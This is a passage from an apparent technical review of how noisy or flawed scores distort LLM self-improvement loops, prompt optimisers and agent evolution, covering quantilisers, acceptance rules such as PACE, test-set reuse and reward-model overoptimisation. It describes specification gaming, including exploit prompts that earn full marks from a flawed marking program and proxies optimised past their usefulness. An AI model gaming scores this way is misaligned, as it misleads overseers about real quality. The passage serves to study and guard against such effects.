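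Guaranteeing quality takes more assumptions than limiting harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits what the designers want into the score and a hidden part that the score leaves out. Suppose unselected variants lose at most k on the hidden part on average, and a quantiliser picks at random from the top fraction q of variants by score. Its expected true performance is then at least its expected score minus k/q, provided the score is never too low. If the score can be too low by up to c, the guarantee drops by a further (1 − q)c/q, which is 90 points for c = 10 points and q = 0.1. If the score can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only a random choice without selection has any guarantee. Test noise makes scores too low about as often as too high, so the guarantee of quality is of little use for a small, noisy test. The limit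 on separate harms, such as deleted records, still holds.

Carey shows that if the possible hidden loss has a ceiling, a quantiliser's guarantee is worse than that of taking the top scorer or not selecting at all. *When to use quantilization* adds that even in the favourable case, selection is worthwhile only if some fairly common choices are much better than average, because lowering q raises the possible loss k/q as well as the score.

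Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated games with deliberately wrong scores. In one, a hopping robot earned its score by leaning forward. Agents trained directly on the scores scored well but played badly in all three games, and the quantilisers did better. But the quantilisers clearly beat plain imitation of human players only with the hopping robot, at q = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game that met the conditions of the guarantee. Carey warns that these quantilisers learned from a sample of recorded play and only approximated a true quantiliser.

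The outcomes the bound permits depend on the starting distribution. In a component search, this could be whatever the language model writes without seeing any scores. If the model does see scores and error messages, and one variant in 50 then contains an exploit that earns full marks, the top 1 per cent consists entirely of exploits even though the bound still holds.

### Why the limits weaken over generations

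The limits so far apply to one round of selection from a fixed distribution. A search that keeps the top fraction q and copies it applies the limit again in every generation. Let Pₜ(a) be variant a's expected share of the population after t generations. Each cut multiplies a share by at most 1/q, so

Pₜ(a) ≤ P₀(a)/qᵗ

If the search keeps the top 10 per cent of variants (q = 0.1) in each of ten generations, the factor is 10¹⁰. Under this bound, something that affects one starting variant in ten billion could end up in every variant. To limit the factor to 100 over ten generations, the search would have to keep the top 63 per cent of variants each time.

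In a small population, copying alone cannot make a variant anywhere near ten billion times more common. A starting population of 1,000 is unlikely to contain a one-in-ten-billion variant at all, and selection among its members can raise any variant's expected share by a factor of at most 1,000. Mutation removes this second limit because every generation brings new variants for selection to act on.

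Mutation also changes the baseline that the factor multiplies. The derivation still works if the baseline is lines of descent that went through the same ten rounds of rewriting without any selection. Designers rarely have such lines to measure, and the lines may be far worse than the starting variants, since rewrites often do damage. No finite factor holds relative to the original distribution, because a rewrite can contain code that had no chance of appearing in the first generation, and any multiple of zero is zero. As a result, a strategy that might choose something outside the starting distribution has no guaranteed minimum performance, which Carey, following Taylor, states as a theorem.

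MIRI acknowledged in 2015 that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends them to multi-step decisions and shows that computing the right policy isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The paper generalises a version for repeated games that assumes independent costs. That assumption fails in an evolving population, because a harmful trait in one generation is likely to reappear in its descendants.

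*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studies an agent that moves between states, some of which show a false reward. If the agent chooses at random among 100 states with high observed rewards, five of which are false, it picks a state with a false reward 5 per cent of the time. An agent that maximises observed reward may go straight to such a state and stay there. The paper's bound on the loss from choosing at random depends heavily on how common high-reward states are, and it weakens when the agent spends most of its time travelling between them.

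When scores are noisy, keeping a top percentage in every round can also favour erratic agents over ones with a better average. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* shows that, under noise, a search method that repeatedly refocuses on the highest scorers improves a quantile of the score instead of the average. Suppose one agent averages 55 with a spread of 2 points from run to run, and another averages 50 with a spread of 20. The steady agent scores above about 58 in one run in ten, and the erratic agent above about 76, so a strict cut-off favours the erratic one. The paper offers a variant of the method that optimises the average.

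### When a crude proxy is good enough

Limiting the harm from selection doesn't guarantee that it does any good. Marklund and colleagues model a designer who can convey only a limited number of bits of information about the true goal. An agent that optimises the resulting proxy without restraint causes a catastrophe unless the number of bits is enormous. But they also prove that restrained optimisation can help, a result they call *Goldilocks' Law*. For any positive number of bits, some proxy within that budget and some level of optimisation pressure give a better expected result than any policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or the goal.

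The restraint works as follows. The agent starts from P₀, an even spread over the best of these uninformed policies. It then chooses a new distribution P to maximise

λ × (expected proxy reward under P) − (KL divergence of P from P₀)

where λ is the optimisation pressure. The solution multiplies each starting policy's probability by e raised to the power of λ times its proxy reward, and rescales. When λ is small, the true value changes by roughly λ times the covariance between proxy and true value among the starting policies, a close relative of the selection term in the Price equation. Gentle pressure therefore helps whenever the proxy and the goal rise together among ordinary policies, even if they part company at the extremes. The exploit example has the same shape, with a small gain from the best of 16 and a loss from the best of 100.

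The theorem assumes a finite number of policies and outcomes, and a goal that depends only on outcomes. It also requires some chance that the starting policies differ in true value, since otherwise there would be nothing to select for. The penalty is infinite for any policy outside the starting set, so the agent never leaves that set, but an evolutionary search that rewrites its own winners can.

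The result shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but not that a designer's existing proxy is suitable, and the gain could be tiny. Marklund and colleagues list two common ways to restrain a system, keeping it close to a base policy and stopping training early, and they accept that both limit how much value it can produce. In a component search, a designer could look for the right stopping point by tracking a second measure that isn't used for selection.

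### How large a gain should be before a change is accepted

Many self-improvement loops keep any change that scores higher than the current version. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang derive a better rule for a single decision. Suppose rewrites change quality by μ on average with a spread of s, and the measured gain has an error with a standard deviation of e. Given a measured gain m, the best estimate of the true effect is μ + h²(m − μ), where h² is again s²/(s² + e²). This estimate is positive only if

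m > −μe²/s²

If rewrites do 2 points of harm on average, their effects vary by 2 points, and the test's error is 6 points, the threshold is 2 × 36/4 = 18 points. A more accurate test lowers the threshold quickly.

| Error (points) | Gain needed to accept (points) | Share of rewrites that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 0.08% |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3.6% |
| 1.5 | 1.1 | 10.6% |

About 16 per cent of these rewrites are real improvements. The test with a 6-point error can almost never identify one, so the rule rejects almost all of them. Cutting the error to 1.5 points takes 16 times as many questions but raises the expected gain per rewrite roughly 600-fold.

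An ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level requires a gain of 1.645 times the error, here 9.9 points, regardless of how good the rewrites tend to be or how much they vary. A rewrite that measures 12 points better would pass, but the best estimate of its true effect is still −0.6 points, because a lucky score is more likely than a real improvement of that size. When rewrites vary more, the test is too strict. With a spread of 6 points, the threshold in Hu and Tang's rule is only 2 points.

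The rule assumes normal distributions, fresh test questions and independent errors, and it does not account for how a decision affects later generations. It also assumes the designer knows μ and s, which in practice have to be estimated from pilot runs. In Hu and Tang's trials, a version of the rule did not beat simple keep-if-better acceptance over complete runs.

### PACE and the limits of a single test

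*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) replaces the fixed threshold with a test based on betting. The current version and the candidate answer the same questions one at a time, and the test ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong. The test starts with a stake of 1 and, on each remaining question, bets half its current stake that the candidate is right. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate if the stake reaches 20 and rejects it if the questions run out first.

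If the candidate is no better than the current version, the bets are at best fair. Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever multiplying a stake by 20 in such a game to no more than one in 20. This limit holds at every point in the game, so the test is *anytime-valid*, meaning that it can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Someone who repeatedly checked an ordinary significance test and stopped at the first good result would exceed its stated error rate.

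A candidate needs eight straight wins to pass, or ten wins if it loses once along the way. With a selection set of 16 questions, few real improvements would win that many. Even with more questions, a fixed bet of this size tends to grow the stake only if the candidate wins more than about 63 per cent of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60 per cent is a real improvement, but its stake tends to shrink, so the test will probably never accept it. Smaller bets would fix this but make decisions slower.

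The 5 per cent limit applies to one fixed candidate on fresh questions. Over 200 worthless candidates, it allows up to ten false acceptances on average. To apply the 5 per cent limit to all 200 together, a designer could raise the target stake from 20 to 4,000, but a candidate would then need 21 straight wins. Such a correction also requires knowing the number of candidates in advance, and ZayxShawn points out that this number is not known in an open-ended run.

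Reusing the questions can invalidate the proof, which requires that a worthless candidate be no more likely to win the next disagreement than to lose it. This requirement fails if the loop picked the candidate because it had already done well on those questions, or derived it from an earlier winner on them. Hu and Tang therefore conclude that the stated error rate no longer holds if the loop chooses the best of several candidates before the test or reuses questions across generations. ZayxShawn presents the guarantee as applying to each decision separately and leaves the behaviour of the whole loop to be determined by experiment.

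### Using one test set many times

Reusing a test to select candidates can quickly inflate their scores. Suppose 400 answer sheets for a test of 400 yes-or-no questions are filled in by coin flips. The best sheet will score about 57 per cent by luck. If the 200 or so sheets that scored above half are combined by majority vote on each question, the combined sheet will score about 71 per cent on these questions but would still score 50 per cent on new ones. When a search only picks the best of k candidates on n questions, its overestimate grows roughly like √((log k)/n). When it uses earlier scores to build new candidates, the overestimate can grow like √(k/n), which is much faster. This could also happen in loops that merge several successful edits or show a model which earlier variants scored well.

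ZayxShawn cites two 2015 papers on this problem, one by Dwork and colleagues on the *reusable holdout* and one by Blum and Hardt on the *Ladder*. Both methods limit what each use of the test set reveals.

The reusable holdout method uses a training set and a holdout set. The designer develops candidates freely on the training set and uses the holdout set only to check their training scores. If a candidate's two scores agree to within a slightly randomised margin, the check returns the training score, which the designer already had. Otherwise, it returns the holdout score plus random noise. Most checks therefore reveal almost nothing about the holdout set. The number of safe checks grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that the number of disagreements stays within a set limit.

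Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder algorithm for the public leaderboards of machine learning competitions. It reports a new best score, rounded, only when a submission beats the old best by at least a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the old best. With a step of 1 point, the reported score can change at most 100 times, no matter how many people submit. There are therefore relatively few possible sequences of feedback, so a test set of reasonable size can give accurate scores for all of them at once.

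With k submissions scored on n test items, the Ladder's guarantee keeps the reported best score within about (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best, apart from a constant factor. Ignoring that factor, this is about 3 percentage points for a million items and 1,000 submissions, and about 31 points for 400 items and 400 submissions. The Ladder may do much better in practice, but its guarantee is too loose to be useful at the sizes that prompt searches use.

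The Ladder also assumes that the submitter sees only the reported score. GEPA chooses parents by their results on individual validation items, and many loops show the model the questions it got wrong. To meet the Ladder's assumption, a search would have to hide this information, at least for the test set that decides what survives, and use separate questions for feedback.

### Exploits that pass a perfect test

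Acceptance thresholds, betting tests and reusable test sets all help determine whether a higher score would recur on new questions. A consistent exploit's higher score does recur, so its gain counts as real under these methods.

If the purchasing prompt that lists every possible figure always includes the right one, and the current prompt gets 60 per cent of questions right, the exploit wins every disagreement. PACE accepts it after eight disagreements, or about 20 questions. Its 40-point gain also clears the Bayes threshold of 18 points, and a larger test only makes the acceptance more certain. A reusable holdout finds no discrepancy, and the Ladder reports a new best score. ZayxShawn makes the related point that the test can't certify improvements its questions don't cover.

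Limits on selection pressure hold back exploits because they cap how often any rare variant can win, whatever the reason. They also hold back equally rare breakthroughs, since the cap does not depend on why a variant scores well. Diversity constraints may preserve other lineages alongside an exploit, but they don't identify the exploit either. To reject the prompt that lists every figure, the company needs information that its marking program does not provide, such as the result of a second check that fails any reply containing more than one figure.

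## Experiments on noisy scores

Researchers measure how much of a search's apparent progress is luck by scoring its variants once during the search and again on questions or repeat attempts that play no part in selection. Several large studies of this kind appeared in 2026. They found that small test sets make a search's progress look greater than it is, but their results differ on whether the components also get worse and whether a stricter acceptance rule helps.

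### Models that rewrite their own instructions

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang tested their version of the breeder's equation on models from Alibaba's Qwen family. A model answers questions under a short instruction. In each generation, it reads the instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The loop scores these on a small set of selection questions, which stays the same throughout the run. The best version replaces the current instruction if it scores higher, a rule called *keep-if-better* below. Hu and Tang estimated true quality using another 600 questions that the loop never uses.

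The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." That instruction was easy to improve for TREC, where 75 to 100 per cent of the first-generation rewrites were better. After the first generation, most rewrites did harm, as reported in the theory section, and using a stronger model to write them barely helped. When a model with 14 billion parameters wrote instructions for one with 1.5 billion, only 9 to 20 per cent of the later rewrites were improvements. With 16 selection questions, the top-scoring rewrite of the four had a real lead over the average rewrite that was only 1 to 51 per cent of its apparent lead.

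Hu and Tang then fixed a design and five hypotheses in writing before starting 336 more runs. They now drew the examples of mistakes from a separate pool, so a larger selection set improved only the scoring. Each cell in the table is the average of eight keep-if-better runs after 20 generations.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Inflation, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Inflation, 256 questions |
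|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, TREC | 13.7 | 17.3 | 24.2 | 1.4 |
| 7 billion, TREC | 14.0 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 1.3 |
| 1.5 billion, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| 1.5 billion, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

Inflation was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. The drop was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77. Using more selection questions clearly improved real quality on TREC but made no detectable difference on GSM8K. On Banking77 there was little to gain, and with 16 questions the loop's own score rose by 12.5 points while the instruction got no better.

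The selection model was accurate on average in the first generation, where its assumptions held because no earlier decision had used the selection questions. With 16 questions, the model implied that selection scores would overstate the gain from accepted changes by an average of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. The model fitted individual tasks less well. On Banking77, it implied an overstatement of 7.0 points, but the observed figure was 12.9.

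Any search looks good when it starts from a one-sentence instruction, so Hu and Tang also ran searches on a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that one of its earlier runs had produced. With 16 selection questions, the average reported gains were 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but the real changes were a loss of 1.5 points and a gain of 0.2, neither distinguishable from zero. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 6.0 and 3.6 points, and the real gains were 4.6 and 2.0.

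### Lock-in on a reused test

Lock-in, described in the theory section, would occur if a version that won by luck kept its lucky score and so became hard to replace. Some results fit this idea. With 16 questions, changes accepted against an already selected version overstated their gain by 5.2 points on average, while the model implies 9.7 for fresh questions. An already inflated score for the current version would make the overstatement smaller.

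The loops also nearly stopped accepting rewrites, possibly because there were few improvements left to find. In runs with 256 selection questions, the share of rewrites that scored above the current version fell from 61 per cent in the first generation to 1.7 per cent in generations 11 to 20. The share that scored better on the 600 held-out questions fell less, from 50 to 16 per cent. Nearly all of these late improvements were smaller than 1.8 points, which is within the held-out test's measurement error, so the loops may not have rejected many good rewrites. The share that were better by more than 1.8 points fell from 32 to 2.3 per cent.

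Drawing new selection questions in every generation should reduce lock-in. Hu and Tang tried this in one setting, TREC with 64 questions. Over three runs, the loops with new questions had a final gain of 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 for loops that reused their questions. The loops with new questions accepted 33 changes, of which 39 per cent were harmful, while the others accepted 16, of which 25 per cent were harmful. So lock-in may protect a loop whose rewrites are mostly bad. But three runs are too few to be sure, and the model also happened to write fewer usable rewrites in the runs with new questions.

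Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, studied the same choice, mainly in program search. A loop can re-score the current version at every comparison, or it can store the score with which that version won. Storing the score halves the number of evaluations per step and gave better results at every budget in simulations. In an exploratory run with a language model, it had no advantage within 400 evaluations. The stored score also overstated true quality, by up to three times the gain in quality that a larger batch of test items would have produced.

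Lock-in remains a conjecture because none of these experiments isolates how much of a winning version's luck its rewrites share. A direct test would change only the current version's recorded score.

### Prompt optimisers

The loops described so far keep a single current version, while GEPA keeps a pool of prompts and returns the one with the best validation score. Hu and Tang ran it with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and a 27-billion-parameter model rewriting the prompts. With 16 validation questions and a budget of 1,000 evaluations, the gain estimated from validation scores was 38.8 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77, but the real gains were 19.2 and 1.2. On GSM8K, the estimated gain was 6.2 points, but the prompt was 0.9 points worse. With 256 validation questions, the estimated and real gains differed by at most about 3 points.

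These are errors in the score that GEPA uses to choose prompts. Agrawal and colleagues measured its published gains on separate test sets, so these errors don't show that the gains are wrong.

MIPROv2, another optimiser, writes a fixed set of candidate instructions and then searches among them. With 16 validation questions, its measured gain was 5.5 points too high on TREC and 6.6 points too high on Banking77. On Banking77, the instructions it returned were slightly worse than the original.

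Other groups have found similar gaps in other systems. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), GEPA raised an agent's reward from 0.672 to 0.874 on 24 validation tasks. On 500 held-out tasks, the same prompt raised it from 0.702 to 0.781, about 40 per cent of the validation gain. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) reports a smaller gap, with accuracy across 17 edited prompts rising by an average of 7.9 points in validation and 5.2 on the test. Three of the 12 prompts that improved in validation did not improve on the test.

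Scores on the questions used for selection can also rise while performance on new questions falls. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes a skill optimiser that gained 15.6 points on its selection questions and lost 3.2 on held-out ones, although the gains from both of the study's GEPA runs on maths problems carried over to new questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found across eleven models that the best score overstated performance more when the search covered more variants, as the optimiser's curse predicts.

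### Agents that carry out long tasks

In Hu and Tang's loops, each instruction had one fixed set of answers within a run, so the luck came from which questions were in the selection set. Agents that take many steps add another source of luck, because the same agent may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. *Feedback Over Form* (2026) evolved small code-writing pipelines and tested each of them once on 25 problems, so one lucky success raised a pipeline's score by 4 points. Scores fell by 5 to 7 per cent when averaged over five attempts. The pipeline that did best on re-testing did not come from the run with the highest score during the search.

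The largest study of this second kind of luck is by Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*. They ran seven methods for evolving prompts, skills, memories or harnesses, with six models, for a total of 1,030 evolution runs. They divide the variance of a method's score into two parts:

- *Evaluation noise* is the variation in score when the same final component takes the same test again.
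- *Run-to-run variance* is the variation in true quality among the components that separate runs of one method produce.

Evaluation noise was largest on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, where its standard deviation reached 4.5 points. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0 to 12.3 points, depending on the method, model and benchmark.

Together these two quantities determine how many runs it takes to compare two methods. Let V be the sum of the two variances and Δ the true difference between the methods. To detect that difference 80 per cent of the time, using a test that raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, each method needs

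N = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/Δ²

runs, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal distribution that correspond to those two rates. Zeng and colleagues surveyed nine papers and found that the median lead of a new method over its strongest rival was 3.4 points. A typical single result on Terminal-Bench has a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, so V is about 16.8. N is then 15.7 × 16.8/11.6, or about 23 runs of each method. The other three benchmarks need 5, 10 and 19. A quarter of the published leads were 1.2 points or less, and confirming a lead of 1.2 points on Terminal-Bench would take about 181 runs.

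Testing each final component many times removes most of the evaluation noise and cuts the 23 runs to about three. It helps less on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, where the number falls from 19 to nine. This is because separate runs of the same method on ALFWorld produce components that differ in actual quality, and re-testing can't remove those differences.

### Whether better variants exist and whether a search can find them

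Zeng and colleagues argue that evolving agents stall because noisy tests cannot identify the good variants that models write. To check that good variants exist, they had a model write 100 skills and tested each one 16 times on each of ten new Terminal-Bench tasks. The estimated success rate rose from 49.2 per cent for a single random skill to 61.8 per cent when the best of the 100 was chosen separately for each task.

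Most of that rise comes from selecting on noise. The same calculation gave 58.4 per cent for 100 simulated skills of identical quality. Real differences between skills account for about 3.4 points beyond that, or 2.2 to 6.4 points under other settings of the statistical model. At the lowest setting, the estimate is uncertain enough that the excess could be zero.

They also highlight one skill that succeeded 57.5 per cent of the time across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average skill. That rate comes from 160 attempts, so its standard error is up to 4 points. The luckiest of 100 identical skills would lead by about 2.5 standard errors, or up to 10 points, so the highlighted skill's lead could be mostly luck. The pool probably does contain helpful skills, but the evidence for them is weaker than the rise from 49.2 to 61.8 suggests.

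On a second pool of 100 skills, common selection methods did no better than chance at picking the better of two skills. Choosing by the outcome of one attempt was right 49.7 per cent of the time. The selection rules of GEPA and of a skill optimiser called SkillOpt-Lite, which used two attempts, were right 48.6 per cent of the time. Language models that read the full record of an attempt were right 45 to 49 per cent of the time.

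This was a hard test. Suppose one skill succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. Trying each once and settling ties with a coin flip identifies the better skill only 55 per cent of the time, however sensible the selection rule. Real searches average scores over a whole validation set, so they should do better.

Re-evaluating complete runs gives stronger evidence. Zeng and colleagues took every intermediate version from runs of GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite on Terminal-Bench, with eight runs for each combination of method and model. The searches had tested each version once on 18 validation tasks, and the researchers tested it eight more times on the same tasks. The agents had improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points according to the searches' scores, but on re-evaluation the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2.

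Luck could explain gains of 7 to 9 points, because the noise measured on the benchmark's 53 test tasks implies an error of 6 or 7 points for a single pass over 18 similar tasks. The runs were also short, with only three rounds for SkillOpt-Lite, which left little time for real improvements to build up. The re-evaluation used the same 18 tasks, so it removed only the luck of individual attempts, and versions that happened to suit those tasks would still score too high.

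The order of tasks can also matter. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-tested agents that write themselves notes as they work through a series of tasks. With the tasks shuffled, an expected improvement of 1.5 per cent became a decline of 4.5 per cent.

### The dispute over acceptance rules

If a loop accepts many changes that only look better, the obvious remedy is to demand stronger evidence. ZayxShawn tested PACE, the betting rule described in the previous section, on Qwen models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. The loops accepted or rejected changes based on 40 questions, and ZayxShawn used another 120 to check whether each accepted change had really helped.

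In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it was a large improvement among otherwise doubtful edits. On GSM8K, keep-if-better accepted about three changes per run, and 30 to 42 per cent of them brought no real gain. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both rules gained 57 points. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE gained 74 points and keep-if-better gained 54, but keep-if-better's gain varied so much across the five runs that the difference may be due to chance.

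PACE's particular method mattered little in that experiment, since an ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did equally well. When ZayxShawn made the planted instruction less harmful, so that removing it raised the score by about 18 points, keep-if-better gained 18 points and PACE gained 14.

In the other experiment, no large improvement was available and the model's answers varied randomly from one attempt to the next. Keep-if-better made 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE made fewer than one. ZayxShawn counted 72 to 100 per cent of the keep-if-better changes as false, meaning that they lowered accuracy or left it unchanged. Under keep-if-better, the smallest model lost 4.9 points, the middle one lost 3.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 7.0 across three runs, and the largest did not change. The experiment shows clearly that keep-if-better makes many unhelpful changes,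 but it gives much weaker evidence that they do damage.

Hu and Tang looked for the same damage. In three early runs on Banking77 with 16 questions, keep-if-better made the instruction 5.4 points worse on average. In the pre-registered repeat, the average loss was 0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero, and only four of the eight runs showed any loss.

The stricter rules they tested did not improve complete runs either. With 16 questions, the Bayes threshold from the previous section ended 2.1 points behind keep-if-better over 32 paired runs. A rule that chose the best rewrite on half the questions and confirmed it on the other half ended 1.6 points behind. Neither difference is statistically clear, but there is no sign of a benefit. An ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level accepted almost no rewrites, and on TREC it ended 7.4 and 12.3 points behind with the two models.

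The same rules do help with single decisions on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average keep-if-better decision lost 0.47 points of real accuracy, while PACE gained 0.02 and the Bayes threshold gained 0.28. A perfect judge would have gained 1.40. Most of the benefit came from accepting fewer changes. Over a whole run, this also means missing real improvements, and lock-in may already make keep-if-better stricter than it looks.

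The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Hu and Tang did not include PACE in their pre-registered runs, but in earlier runs, three for each setting, they tried a closely related method with variable bets. With 16 questions, that method never accepted anything. With 64 questions on TREC, it gained 16.0 points with the small model and 5.9 with the larger one, while keep-if-better gained 17.8 and 15.4. On Banking77, it left the instruction unchanged and outperformed keep-if-better, which did harm in those early runs. Hu and Tang's smallest model also had 1.5 billion parameters, so they never tested the half-billion-parameter size at which ZayxShawn saw the clearest damage.

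The amount of improvement available probably explains much of the rest. A strict rule does no harm when no real gains remain, and it works well when the only gain is large enough to pass easily. On TREC, many modest improvements were available to the loops, and a strict rule with few questions missed most of them.

Quality can still fall under keep-if-better. Li re-scored both versions on a new random batch of test items at every step, and runs that started from a good program kept losing quality over 300 steps. The theory predicts a decline under these conditions. The losses were small. In one comparison, programs that an earlier search had selected lost about 0.2 points on a 100-point scale over 50 steps.

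*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a stricter rule than PACE. It divides a total allowance for errors among all the edits and gives later edits less, so the allowance covers an unlimited series of decisions. This would presumably worsen the trade-off seen on TREC, because later improvements need ever stronger evidence. The paper does not prove that the combined system is safe when the model proposing edits can adapt to the test.

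### Whether larger test sets solve the problem

A larger selection set makes a search's scores more accurate, but on a fixed budget the search can test fewer variants. MIPROv2's results show the benefit of accuracy alone, because it chose from nearly the same candidates whatever the size of the set. On TREC, its real gain was 5.8 points with 16 questions and 11.4 points with 256, which took 16 times as much evaluation.

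GEPA had a fixed evaluation budget, so using more validation questions meant testing fewer prompts. After 2,250 evaluations, it had a pool of 91 prompts when it used 16 validation questions and only nine when it used 256. The real gains on TREC were almost the same, at 18.5 points with the small set and 19.0 with the large one. The apparent gain was 26.5 points too high with the small set and slightly too low with the large one. A designer who wants only a good prompt might reasonably choose the small set, as long as nobody relies on its scores to estimate the real gain.

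When the agent is erratic, repeating attempts helps in the same way as adding questions. In a follow-up experiment, Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per validation task instead of relying on one. Over 16 runs of SkillOpt-Lite, the mean final test score rose from 61.4 to 64.4 per cent. With single attempts, an ordinary version sometimes scored as high as 80 per cent by luck, and the run then stalled because no later version could beat that score. This resembles lock-in, but the experiment doesn't isolate that effect, since averaging also improves every other choice in the run. Li likewise found that larger batches led to higher quality after 150 steps in six of seven settings.

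A search can also use fewer evaluations by testing some variants less than others. In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) evolved agent harnesses with 300 search questions. They tested the first ten candidates on all 300 and most later ones on only 60, then gave the leading candidates extra tests before the final choice. This took about half as many evaluations as testing everything in full, and average performance was higher in most settings. Each setting had only three runs, so the improvement in performance is less certain than the reduction in evaluations.

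Most of the 60 questions were the same for every candidate. Two versions of a harness tend to fail the same questions, so comparing them on shared questions cancels out the luck of drawing easy or hard ones. For candidates within 3 points of each other, shared and informative questions gave the same order as the full 300 about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for questions drawn separately at random for each candidate.

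These results may not hold for larger systems or longer runs. Hu and Tang's biggest model had 27 billion parameters, and their loops lasted 20 generations. With 16 questions, average inflation was still rising slowly, from 11.8 points in generations 4 to 10 to 13.6 in generations 11 to 20, so longer runs may do somewhat worse. Stronger models might give steadier results, but in Zeng and colleagues' data, noise shrank mainly where success rates were already near 100 per cent, leaving little room for improvement. They expect less noise in searches that evolve programs and score them exactly, as for many of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, but did not test any.

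Reporting progress accurately takes fewer evaluations than selecting accurately. Hu and Tang scored only the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions never used for selection. For a loop with 16 selection questions, this added a tenth to the evaluation budget. It removed the average bias of 10.8 points in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The average real gain in those runs was 6.2 points, only slightly more than the remaining error, so a check of this size can expose a large false gain, but confirming a real gain of a few points would take several hundred questions.

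## Experiments on exploits and how they spread

Exploits still work on new questions and over repeated attempts, so researchers studying them need a second measure of quality without the first one's flaw. The best-known early experiment used a large model as that second measure.

### Rising scores and falling quality

Chatbot developers often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and then optimise the chatbot against its scores. Measuring the harm from optimising too far would take a huge number of human judgements, so in their 2022 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a *gold* reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a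 language model against a proxy and treated the gold model's scores as the true quality of its answers.

They optimised in two ways, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model's weights in many small steps so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score follows these curves:

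- best-of-n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects how useful the proxy is at first, and β how quickly its errors erode the gain. The first curve is an upside-down parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the starting quality at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. The divergence of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n, so quality declines slowly as n increases. If quality peaks at the best of 100, three quarters of the gain remains at the best of 9,000, and all of it is gone only at around the best of five million.

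The second curve falls back to the starting quality at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. But reinforcement learning covers that distance quickly because each step builds on the model changed by the previous one. An evolutionary search that uses its winners as parents also builds on earlier changes, so it may pass its peak much sooner than the best-of-n figures suggest.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence than a good fit alone, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can fit many things. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.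 Adding a penalty for divergence during reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. It didn't improve the gold score at any given divergence, though this result may depend on the training settings.

Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because under the breeder's equation quality would still rise. The proxies' errors must therefore have either had heavier tails, as in the theory section, or favoured particular kinds of answer. One weakness of the experiment is that the gold model is only a model, so the peak could be in a different place for human judges.

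Later research has confirmed the general pattern. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their revised law includes the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and it accounts for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in their results.

Quality does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover, depending on the conditions. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

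Using several reward models and scoring cautiously when they disagree can also reduce the damage substantially, especially when the training labels are noisy, according to earlier experiments described in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). Some damage remains because all the models share some errors.

### Programs that score well and find nothing

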